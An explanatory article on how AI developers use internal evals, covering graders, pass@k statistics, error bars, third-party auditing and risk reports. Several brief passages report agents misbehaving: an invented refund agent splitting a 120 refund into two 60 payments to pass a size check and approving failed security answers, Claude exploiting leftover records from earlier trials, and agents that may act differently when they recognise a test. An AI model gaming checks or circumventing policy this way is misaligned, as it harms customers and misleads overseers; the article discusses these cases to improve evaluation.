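# What internal evals can and cannot establish about AI models

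## What is the difference between an internal eval and an independent assessment?

An eval, short for evaluation, is a test that gives an AI system a task and scores the result by a stated rule. Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run evals throughout development, mostly to find out whether a change made a model better or broke something that used to work. In an internal eval, the developer of the model or product being tested designs the test, runs it and interprets the results.

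Developers publish many of their internal eval results, usually as a table of scores released with a new model, often alongside a long document about its safety. Customers and regulators who read these scores did not write the tests and usually can't rerun them, but they want to know whether to believe the company. They would like an independent assessment, meaning a judgment by a body that the developer does not own or control and whose reward does not depend on the finding. An internal eval and an independent assessment can look alike, since both may use the same tasks and produce a number.

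### A refund as a test case

Traditional software testing is not enough for AI models, according to OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, because the same input can produce different outputs.

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software tools over many steps. Suppose a shop uses one for customer support, and an annoyed customer asks for a refund. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, contains an eval for almost exactly this situation.

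The task is a single test case, consisting of the customer's complaint, the starting state of the shop's records, and the conditions that count as success. One attempt at the task is a trial. A grader is the code, model or person that scores the attempt. In Anthropic's example, several graders score the same trial. Code checks afterwards whether the shop's records show that the support ticket is closed and the refund has gone through. More code reads the log of the agent's actions and checks that it verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A second language model uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed some empathy, explained the resolution clearly and stuck to what the refund policy allows.

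The check on the records is needed because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" when no refund exists in the database. A grader that read only the conversation would pass that response.

The harness is the software, tools and settings around a model when someone tests or uses it. One part sets up the task, records each step and adds up the scores. Another part lets the model act by giving it instructions, a way to look up orders and a way to issue refunds. Anthropic calls the first part the evaluation harness and the second the agent harness, but points out that testing an agent means testing the model and its harness together. A score therefore depends on both, and the same model may well fail the same task without the tool that fetches the refund policy.

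Because the agent behaves differently from run to run, one trial is weak evidence, so teams run several. The score can depend heavily on how they combine the trials. Suppose the agent has a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − 0.75)^k. The chance that all *k* succeed, written pass^k, is 0.75^k. With three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k is the relevant figure for a programmer who asks for three drafts and keeps the best one. The shop needs pass^k because it has to serve every refund customer properly, and its chance of doing that for three in a row is only 42%.

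A developer that looks at these numbers and says "our agent handles refunds reliably" is claiming more than the eval measured. This claim is a self-assessment, which is a developer's own stated conclusion about its model's capability, quality or safety. To reach it from the score, someone had to decide that the tasks resemble real customers' requests, that the graders are right, and that the score is high enough to call the agent reliable.

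### What the result is for

The team that builds the agent wants to know what to change next, so the best test is one it can rerun the same day. OpenAI advises developers to write narrowly scoped tests at every stage and to run them on every change. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a system at Descript, a video-editing software company, that replays real user projects whenever the underlying model changes and returns figures on quality, cost, delay and errors in under six hours. Anthropic suggests that a test set of 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures is a great start, since early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample.

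A test of a single behaviour, such as whether the agent verifies identity before it pays out, also shows the team what to fix. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe a common trap: a team runs a broad public benchmark, sees the overall score move by a few percentage points, and has no idea why. Some single-behaviour tests contain tasks the agent still mostly fails (capability evals), and others contain tasks it already passes (regression evals).

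To tell whether a change helped, a team needs little more than the same test before and after, and the test doesn't have to be representative. Suppose the team collects thirty tasks from its list of past complaints, and its agent passes 12 with the old instructions and 25 with rewritten ones. The rewrite very probably helped, at least on problems of that sort, and the team can move on.

A retailer deciding whether to buy the agent would find the score of 25 out of 30 hard to interpret. The thirty tasks are old failures, so they may be harder than the average request, in which case the agent is better than its score. But the team has spent weeks fixing exactly those failures, so the agent may do worse on the next thirty. The vendor also wrote the graders, set up the harness and decided when to stop. These choices were sensible for a team trying to improve a product, but the resulting score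 does little to help the retailer decide.

It would help the retailer if someone other than the vendor chose the test's tasks and matched them to the requests the retailer's customers send, in roughly the same proportions, including requests with typos and requests from people asking for things they aren't entitled to. A bad result must also be possible, and the retailer must hear about it if it happens. A good score is weak evidence if the retailer would never have been shown a bad one.

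A test like that is too slow and expensive to run after every small change, and it would be a waste to hold a team's everyday evals to the same standard. But Anthropic lists among the drawbacks of automated evals that they can "create false confidence" where they do not match real usage. That risk exists inside the company too, but it grows when a result is shared outside, because readers there don't work with the people who know how the test came about.

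### Who does the testing

A common way to sort testers is by their distance from the developer. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), a short talk by an MIT doctoral student, presents a spectrum from first-party to second-party to third-party testing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as in-house, contracted and independent testing.

First-party testers are the developer's own staff. They know the system best and can examine parts of it that outsiders can't see. Longpre calls the company teams phenomenal but argues that their coverage is limited. He estimated that general-purpose AI systems had already reached about a billion people, across tens or hundreds of languages, and an internal team probably has no fluent speaker of many of those languages. First-party testers are also the least independent of the three, because their employer decides what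 to do with their findings.

Second-party testers are outsiders who work by arrangement with the developer. Longpre's examples are the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and OpenAI's red-teaming network, a pool of outside experts who try to make models misbehave. Such testers bring expertise the company may lack, and they may see unreleased models or information that is not public. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant this kind of access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

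Third-party testers don't need an arrangement with the company. Any user, journalist, researcher or well-meaning hacker can test a released product and report what they find. Some are doctors, lawyers or speakers of languages that no one at the company knows. Longpre and colleagues add that outsiders can respond quickly to new problems and have no conflict of interest. But third-party testers usually have the least access. Most have only the public product and whatever the company has disclosed, and Brundage and colleagues warn that these disclosures rarely include the exact conditions of an internal test, or any sign that the company softened or withheld a bad result.

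Longpre concludes that the three complement one another. Developers seem to accept much of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, lists several reasons to bring in outsiders, including confirming safety claims, adding independence of method and supplementing in-house expertise.

People do not always mean the same thing by these labels. Longpre and colleagues place the UK AI Security Institute in a category they elsewhere describe as "contracted", although it answers to the British government. This is presumably because it can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. The term "third-party" is more ambiguous. For Longpre and colleagues, it suggests someone who needs nobody's permission. Brundage and colleagues use it for auditors who would have deep access to a company's confidential information, under an agreement with that company and possibly at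 its expense. Such an auditor would sit close to the middle of Longpre's spectrum. Readers who see "third-party testing" in a press release should therefore ask which arrangement it refers to.

### External and independent

An external assessor works for a different organisation but may still not be independent. Suppose the refund agent's vendor hires a testing firm, gives it the thirty tasks and the graders, and keeps the right to approve the write-up. The firm can usefully confirm that the vendor counted correctly, but the retailer is still relying on the vendor's test. The result would be more informative if the firm chose its own tasks, and better still if it could also publish whatever it found, even with the vendor paying. Independence comes in degrees, and an arrangement can be independent in one respect but not in another.

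In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that current evaluation practice is closer to dependent than independent. They say the companies that build the most capable models largely control what an evaluation covers, who carries it out, who pays for it, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. Outside evaluation typically happens because a company has opted into it or commissioned it, so the company sets the terms.

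An evaluator can also depend on parties other than the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to the models. Its opening case is a joint exercise in 2025 in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested AI agents. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the published report. However, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and nothing in the published record shows Kenya running a model. The paper acknowledges that the record does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

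Adan and colleagues compared twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never reached more than partial independence. Twelve projects, coded from public documents, are weak evidence for a general rule. But the pattern is plausible, because an evaluator has a reason to be careful about what it reports if someone else can withdraw its access.

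### System cards and risk reports

Developers' self-assessments mostly reach the public in two kinds of document. One is the system card, in which a company describes the properties and risks of a model or product it has just released. "Model card" is an older term, now used almost interchangeably. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentator's review of it.

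A single card tends to mix several kinds of evidence. In its card for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five evals of hacking ability alongside tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on a simulated computer network. Anthropic also stated its view that Opus 5 poses no greater chemical or biological risk than another of its models, Mythos 5, and gave this as its reason for the level of protection it chose. The Institute's tests are outside evidence. The judgment about chemical and biological risk is a self-assessment, and so is the choice of which outside results to include and how to frame them. Self-assessments can still go against a company's commercial interests. In the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic cited a large jump in capabilities as its reason for not releasing the model generally.

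A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits it to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. In it, the company must describe how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence from evals, and the safeguards in place, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

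Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company usually seeks some outside feedback on drafts and intends to work toward regular public review by outsiders. The policy requires a full external review in only two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. The second is when a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the reports as a gain in transparency but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

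## How do development teams use evals to improve a model?

Engineers use evals to fix everyday problems long before their company writes a system card. In *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, Husain (2024) describes how this need arose at the software company Rechat, where he worked on Lucy, an AI assistant for estate agents. Lucy improved quickly at first as the team rewrote its prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, but then progress stalled. Each time the team fixed one failure, others appeared, and the team had only a general impression of how well Lucy did across all its tasks. Rechat now has hundreds of small automated tests and adds more as users run into new failures.

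Anthropic's engineering guide of January 2026 describes the full cycle. A team collects tasks, decides what counts as success, chooses graders, runs the agent several times on each task and reviews what happened. The team then changes something and reruns the tests.

### Writing the tasks

The first 20 to 50 tasks can come from checks the team already does by hand before each release. After that, Anthropic suggests taking tasks from the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. A team with no users yet can make up plausible requests. Husain had a language model write fifty different instructions for adding a contact to Rechat's database, each paired with a later question about that contact. If the question didn't return exactly one contact, Rechat's AI assistant, Lucy, had failed either to save the contact or to find it.

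Writing an eval task makes engineers settle what the agent should do in an odd case, which they can disagree about even after reading the same product description. According to Anthropic, two experts judging a good task would independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. "Refund the 40 paid for the kettle to the original card and close the ticket" would probably meet that standard, but "Deal with the complaint properly" would not.

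The task instructions must also cover everything the grader will check. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, required a script but didn't specify where to save it. The grader checked only one location, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail.

To catch such faults, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, an answer known to pass all the graders. This shows that the task is possible and that the graders work. Without a reference solution, a team can't tell a broken task from a hard one. If a leading model fails a task in all 100 trials, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first.

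A set of tasks can also be lopsided. When Anthropic added web search to its Claude chatbot, it wanted the model to search for the weather but to answer from memory when someone asked who founded Apple. A test set containing only questions that require a search would have rewarded a model that searched for almost everything. The test set for the refund agent from the previous section needs the same balance, so some of its customers should not be entitled to a refund.

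### Choosing graders and reading transcripts

Grading with code is cheapest and gives the same result every time, but it tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A model can grade open-ended work, but its grades vary and someone has to check them against human judgment. People judge quality best, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic suggests using code where possible, a model where necessary, and people sparingly, mainly to check the other graders.

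Its guide also advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not think of. In a simulated airline booking, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the eval counted this as a failure, though a real airline might have considered it one too. But sometimes the steps do matter. The refund agent has to check the customer's identity before it pays, even if the payment turns out to be correct and goes to the right person.

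Each trial should start from a clean copy of the test environment. In some of its internal evals, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials.

After an eval run, someone has to read the transcripts, the complete records of what the agent wrote and did. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, along with ambiguous instructions and some tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. A team that trusted the first score might have spent weeks trying to improve a model that could already do the tasks.

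Transcripts can also show a team what to change. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a system prompt, a set of instructions sent to the model with every request. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on the product, explains that the team read transcripts of colleagues' sessions and found contradictory instructions. One told the model to leave documentation as appropriate, and another told it not to add comments. The team then deleted more than 80% of the system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evals. Without those evals, deleting that much would have been risky, since each line was presumably there for a reason.

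### Capability evals and regression evals

Capability evals contain tasks the agent still mostly fails, so a score of 30% is expected and leaves plenty of room to improve. Regression evals contain tasks the agent already passes, so the score should be close to 100%, and 90% is usually a problem.

Once the agent passes a capability task reliably, the task moves to the second set, which Anthropic calls graduation. The task can no longer measure progress, but it can still show whether a later change undoes that progress. The capability set then needs harder tasks, or the team will stop noticing real improvements. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its evals tested coding in a single step and the model's gains were on longer tasks. Qodo had to build new tests to see those gains.

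Some teams write capability tasks for features that no current model can support. They expect models to fail these tasks for months, and they rerun them when a new model arrives to see which features have become possible.

How strict a team should be about regressions is partly a business decision. Husain argues that tests of AI products, unlike ordinary software tests, don't necessarily need a 100% pass rate, because the right rate depends on which failures the company will tolerate. For example, a shop might accept an occasional clumsy apology from its AI product, but not refunds to people who aren't its customers.

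### What counts as reliable

Before a task can graduate, a team has to decide what "reliably" means. The refund agent had a 75% chance of success per attempt, which gave it a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). With ten attempts, pass@k rises above 99.99% and pass^k falls below 6%.

Researchers first used pass@k to measure models that write code. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k for work where consistency matters.

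In practice, nobody knows the agent's true chance of success. The team only knows that it succeeded in *c* out of *n* trials. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard estimates, in which C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* trials out of *n*:

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded. Suppose the agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials. There are 56 ways to pick three trials and 20 ways to pick three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing 6/8 instead gives 42%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average. Both formulas assume that earlier trials don't affect later ones, which is another reason to start each trial from a clean environment.

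Teams usually average these figures over many tasks, and two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^3 scores. Suppose one agent always passes the same three quarters of its tasks and never passes the rest. Its pass^3 is 75%. Another agent has a 75% chance of passing each task, so its pass^3 is 42%. The first agent probably lacks something it needs for certain tasks, such as a tool or a piece of information. The second can do every task but is inconsistent, and clearer instructions might help.

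Real agents succeed consistently on some tasks and inconsistently on others. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks of one type. It got 15 of them right every time and 26 right at least once. The 11 tasks it got right only once or twice would be a good place for a developer to start, since the model can already do them some of the time.

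### A change that helps and harms

This example, in which all figures are invented, shows how the two kinds of eval work together. The team behind the refund agent has a capability eval of 20 tasks and a regression eval of 40, and runs each task five times. The capability tasks are awkward cases, such as an exchange for a more expensive item or a refund split between a gift card and a bank card. With the current instructions, the agent passes 38 of the 100 capability trials and 198 of the 200 regression trials.

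The transcripts show that the agent often gives up early and hands the customer to a human. An engineer adds a line telling the agent to do everything it can to resolve the request first. The capability score rises to 61, but the regression score falls to 181. If the team had pooled all 300 trials, it would have seen passes rise from 236 to 242 and might have shipped the change.

Nearly all the new failures come from five regression tasks. In one, a customer wants a refund of 120 and the agent may refund no more than 100, so it should hand the case to a human. Instead, it now makes two refunds of 60. Each passes the check on refund size, and the trial fails only because the task expected no refund. In three others, the agent accepts a return after the deadline, sends money to a different card, or approves a customer who answered the security question incorrectly. The agent used to decline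 all these requests or hand them to a human, but the new line has led it to find ways around the rules.

In the fifth case, the test is out of date. The customer's card has expired, and the test requires a handover, but the agent now correctly offers store credit under the shop's policy. The team changes the test to accept either outcome, which raises the regression score for the new instructions to 186.

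The engineer then rewrites the line to instruct the agent to keep trying as long as the refund policy allows, and to hand over as soon as it doesn't.

| Instructions (invented figures) | Capability trials passed, of 100 | Regression trials passed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 198 |
| "Do everything you can" | 61 | 186 |
| "Do everything the policy allows" | 57 | 199 |

The team ships the third version, which may have lost a little capability, though a gap of four trials could easily be chance. The team also adds the split payment to the regression eval as a separate task, and moves the capability tasks that the agent now passes five times out of five into that eval. It has also learned that the agent's habit of giving up too early had been keeping it from breaking the rules, which none of the scores showed.

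The team found the problem by looking at which tasks failed together. A single failed task would have been much less informative, because a language model can fail a task it passed yesterday even when nothing has changed. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier argument by Ma and colleagues that testers of such systems should look for regressions in groups of related cases, because a single case is too noisy and the overall score is too coarse.

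### Evals that can block a release

Some companies automatically block a change that gets a bad eval result. Dropbox did this for Dash, an assistant that searches a company's documents and answers questions about them. According to *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025), every pull request (a proposed code change) triggered about 150 carefully chosen queries, with results in under ten minutes. The queries included questions in other languages and questions that the documents could not answer.

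Only some scores could block a change. A missing citation blocked it, as did falling below a fixed limit on measurable qualities, such as how well the system found the relevant documents or how fast it answered. A model scored tone and narrative quality against a rubric, and those scores only went onto a dashboard. This seems sensible, since it would be hard to justify delaying a release over one model's rating of another model's tone.

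Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many regressions came from prompt edits, since they might have expected most to come from switching to a new model. Changing a single word in an instruction could make citations much less accurate. Reviewers rarely catch this by eye, because the edited instruction still reads well.

An online course from Anthropic describes such a case, set at an insurance company whose programmers use Claude. Claude's instruction file has a line against logging the full contents of responses, which can include personal data. Someone trims the file to fit on one page and drops the line, which looks redundant because another safeguard already hides every field tagged as personal. When the eval suite runs, Claude logs a whole response, including an untagged free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. One of the five checks fails, so the change cannot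 go through until the line is restored.

The course also recommends that the team responsible for each incident in the live product write a permanent regression test for it. The Claude Code team does this for its AI code reviewer. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu explained that after an incident the team finds the pull requests that caused it and adds them to an eval set, so that later versions of the reviewer don't miss the same mistakes. The team has gradually let the reviewer check less critical parts of the code alone, after seeing that it caught all the issues there, but human owners still review changes to the core.

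Teams also turn user complaints into evals. Users disliked it when Claude Code suggested it was time to go to sleep, or finished two parts of a five-part job and asked whether to continue. A test that checks only whether the code works would miss both problems. Wu's team ranks such complaints by priority and builds evals for them one by one. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a system prompt change was an improvement, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

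The same test sets help companies decide whether to adopt a new model. Descript built the evals for its video-editing agent around three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. Anthropic's *Descript brings creative taste to agentic video editing with Claude* reports that Descript uses more than 100 test cases drawn from real requests, weighted toward difficult edits, and that it took half a day to identify Claude Opus 4.6's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic sells the winning model, so the case study's comparison with rival models deserves some caution, but its account of how Descript works is more useful. Not breaking things matters most, because users get much angrier when the agent does too much than when it misjudges their taste.

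Bolt, whose product builds apps from written descriptions, started building evals only after its agent was widely used, and took three months to build a system. The system uses code analysis, agents that try out the finished apps in a browser, and model graders. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) reports that Bolt's staff also tried Opus 4.6 by hand before its release, and kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid biasing one another.

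"We trust no eval," says Alberti, a representative of the coding-agent company Cognition, in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, explaining that scores have misled the company before. Cognition's most discerning engineers use each new model for a real day's work and ask whether they would keep the code. This is still a test with a standard for success, but it is slow and hard to repeat, so it would be impractical for checking the twenty small prompt edits a team might make in a week. It makes more sense for a rare and expensive decision, like switching models.

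### Checking the model that grades

Many of these systems depend on a model grader, often called an "LLM judge". *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reported that 52% of surveyed teams building agents used one, while 74% had people check the outputs. In the paper's case studies, every team with a model grader also used human reviewers. Some sent cases where the grader's confidence was low to experts and spot-checked the rest.

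Teams need to check the grader because it makes mistakes too. OpenAI warns that model graders tend to rate longer answers higher, and that the order of two answers can affect the result. Anthropic recommends using a separate grader for each quality and allowing graders to answer "Unknown" when there is too little information to decide.

Calibration means comparing the grader's verdicts with people's and adjusting the grader until the two match well enough. Every few days, Husain sent a colleague a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 answers, and the colleague marked each one good or bad and wrote down why. Husain then revised the grader's prompt until its verdicts came close to his colleague's. At Dropbox, engineers labelled a sample of outputs by hand every few weeks and manually reviewed 5–10% of the regression suite for each release.

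The obvious measure of a grader's success, how often it agrees with humans, can make the grader look better than it is. If 90 of 100 answers are good, a grader that passes everything will agree with a careful human 90% of the time without catching one bad answer. The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for this by counting only the agreement beyond what chance would produce. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), human reviewers who had not seen the model grader's verdicts agreed with it on 90.4% of rulings, yet kappa was only 0.61. Those two figures imply that the reviewers and the grader would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, and that their actual agreement covered about 15 of the remaining 25 percentage points.

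For a development team it is more useful to know the two error rates separately. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what they do to a score. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the chance that the grader passes a correct answer, and q₀ the chance that it fails an incorrect one. The expected score is then

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

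If a grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, an agent that gets half its answers right will score 60% on average, and one that gets 90% right will score 84%. The grader overstates the weaker agent's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, so a true improvement of 40 points appears as 24.

If the team knows the error rates, it can correct the distortion by computing (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), which turns the 60% back into 50%. To estimate the rates, people have to label a sample of answers that the grader has also judged. In one setting that Lee and colleagues examine, narrowing the true score to a range of 10 percentage points took about 200 labelled examples. That is manageable, but it is several times the size of the test set a small team might start with.

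When a team compares two versions of an agent, the grader's errors may not cancel out if the versions make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the old agent is right 60% of the time, and the grader described above gives it 66%. The new agent is right only 55% of the time, but its wrong answers are so fluent that the grader passes half of them, and it scores 72%. The team sees a gain of six points when accuracy actually fell by five. If it then applies the correction using error rates measured on the old agent, the apparent gain grows to ten points. These figures are invented, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this sort in real data from MMLU-Pro, a public test of knowledge and reasoning. This is why people should label some answers from the new version too, especially when the change affects how the agent writes.

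Model graders can be as accurate as human reviewers, or more accurate. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether two business agents had completed their tasks. For one agent, the model grader was right 75.6% of the time, human reviewers 67.9%, and the two working together 82.1%. For the other, the grader and the humans were each right 75.0% of the time, and together they reached 81.7%. This was not a controlled experiment, but the results are consistent with the practice of using both.

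### Why insiders are better placed

Most of this work would be difficult for anyone outside the company, starting with deciding what to test. Descript knows from its users that they mind an overreaching edit more than a tasteless one, while an outside tester could easily have assumed the opposite. Anthropic argues that the people closest to the users should define success, and encourages product managers and even salespeople to contribute tasks.

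Insiders also see failures first. Good evals draw much of their material from support tickets and records of real conversations, which are usually confidential. Dropbox continuously scored a sample of live traffic and turned poor answers into new test cases. An outsider would have to guess at such failures or wait for users to complain in public.

Development teams can also test a model before its release. Dropbox ran its queries on changes that nobody outside the company had seen, and most of the versions it tested probably never reached a customer. A tester who gets only the finished product can't help choose between those versions.

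Insiders' biggest advantage may be that they can find the cause of a failure and fix it. When an answer from Dash was marked wrong, Dropbox's engineers checked whether the system had failed to retrieve the right document, had retrieved it but ignored it, or had answered correctly and been misgraded. Each problem needs a different fix, and engineers need internal logs to tell them apart. After users complained in spring 2026 about a decline in Claude Code that Anthropic's evals had not initially picked up, the company promised in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* to run a broad set of evals for every change to the system prompt. It also said it would keep removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. Customers might notice that the answers have got worse, but they cannot run that experiment on Anthropic's own prompt.

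Outsiders can do some of this work if the company gives them access. Husain, a consultant, could help Rechat because he had its prompts, customer database and logs of Lucy's conversations. Anthropic hired outside testers to attack Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether the agent may take an action without asking the user. According to Wu, the company then fixed every problem they found.

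## Why can a test guide development well and still overstate the result?

Suppose the refund agent's eval has grown to 500 tasks, and the agent attempts each one once and either passes or fails. Suppose also that its true pass rate is 90%, meaning it would pass nine in ten of all the possible requests the team drew those tasks from. The team can only estimate this rate from the score.

### How far a score moves by chance

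A different sample of 500 requests would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard sampling statistics to this problem. The standard error measures how far a score typically is from the true rate. For pass-or-fail tasks it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. With a 90% pass rate and 500 tasks, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so this agent will usually score between 87.4% and 92.6%.

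If the team tests the old and new agents on separate samples of 500 tasks each, both scores are noisy. The standard error of the difference is √(1.34² + 1.34²), or 1.9 points. The scores must differ by about 3.7 points (1.96 × 1.9) before the team can tell the agents apart at the usual 95% level. The team would usually miss a real improvement from 90% to 92%.

The team can detect smaller differences by giving both agents the same tasks. An unusually hard set then lowers both scores, and the difference stays about the same. Only the tasks on which the agents get different results matter. If 20 of the 500 tasks (4%) change result, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.04/500), or 0.9 points, and the smallest detectable difference falls to about 1.8 points. If the new agent solves 15 of those 20 tasks and the old agent solves the other 5, the new agent is probably better, but a split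 of 12 to 8 could easily be chance. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practical, because it requires no extra testing.

This is why a fixed suite is good at catching regressions. If 17 tasks that used to pass now fail, and only 3 that used to fail now pass, something has probably broken, and the team knows which 17 transcripts to read. The suite would reveal the fault even if the agent scored 90% on it but would score only 80% with real customers.

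All of this assumes 500 separate tasks. If the team wrote 50 complaints and reworded each one ten times, and the agent always passes or fails all ten versions together, the eval effectively has 50 tasks and a standard error of 4.2 points. Miller found a milder case in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Running 100 tasks five times each also helps less than running 500 separate tasks. In an example of Miller's, answering every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions were chosen for the eval.

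### No failures in 500 trials

Some failures are so serious that the team hopes never to see one, such as a refund to someone impersonating a customer. Suppose the team stages 500 impersonation attempts and the agent refuses them all. The formula above gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right, because the agent might still grant the 501st request.

The team would do better to ask how high the true failure rate p could be, given that it saw no failures. The chance of 500 successes in a row is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. This is a case of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. If 10,000 impostors a year ask the shop for a refund, a perfect test result is compatible with about 60 wrong refunds. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 trials without a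 failure.

The rule assumes that the staged attempts resemble real ones and that the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. It also fails if the team kept changing the agent until all 500 trials passed, because the team would then have stopped only when it got a perfect result.

### Picking the best of twenty

Suppose the team writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions, tests them all and ships the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the wording makes no difference, so every version has a true pass rate of 90%. The scores will still vary by chance.

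If the team tests each version on its own fresh sample of 500 tasks, the errors in the 20 scores are independent. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 1.34 points, so the winning version will score about 92.5% on average, and the team will think it has gained 2.5 points when it has gained nothing. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

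In practice the team would use the same 500 tasks for every version, so the errors would be correlated. An easy set of tasks raises all 20 scores together, so only the noise that the versions don't share can help one of them win. If any two versions get different results on 4% of tasks, the unshared noise in each score has a standard deviation of √(0.02/500), or 0.63 percentage points. The 0.02 is half of 4% because the difference between two versions contains the noise of both. The winning score then averages about 91.2%.

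Picking the top scorer can still be the right decision. Suppose the versions' true pass rates do differ, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors are again independent. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.34²), or 1.67 points, and the winner's score will be about 3.1 points above the average. Only 1²/1.67², or 36%, of that lead is real, so the winner is truly about 1.1 points better than average. The team has improved its agent, but the measured improvement is almost three times the real one.

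| The 20 versions | Winner's average score on the tasks used to choose it | Its average score on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Equally good, same tasks, any two differ on 4% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| True rates vary by about 1 point, independent errors | 93.1% | 91.1% |

The team can get the figures in the last column from a held-out set, which is a set of test tasks kept away from the people and processes that improve the model. The winner was lucky on the tasks used to select it, and that luck doesn't carry over to new tasks. With 500 held-out tasks, the score still has a standard error of about 1.3 points, but it is no longer biased upward.

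Teams usually try one edit after another and keep whatever scores better, which also selects for luck. Hu and Tang (2026) automated this process in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. A language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions in each round, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small test set. When that set had 16 items, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the runs where the researchers also scored every candidate on the held-out items, most rewrites after the first made the model worse.

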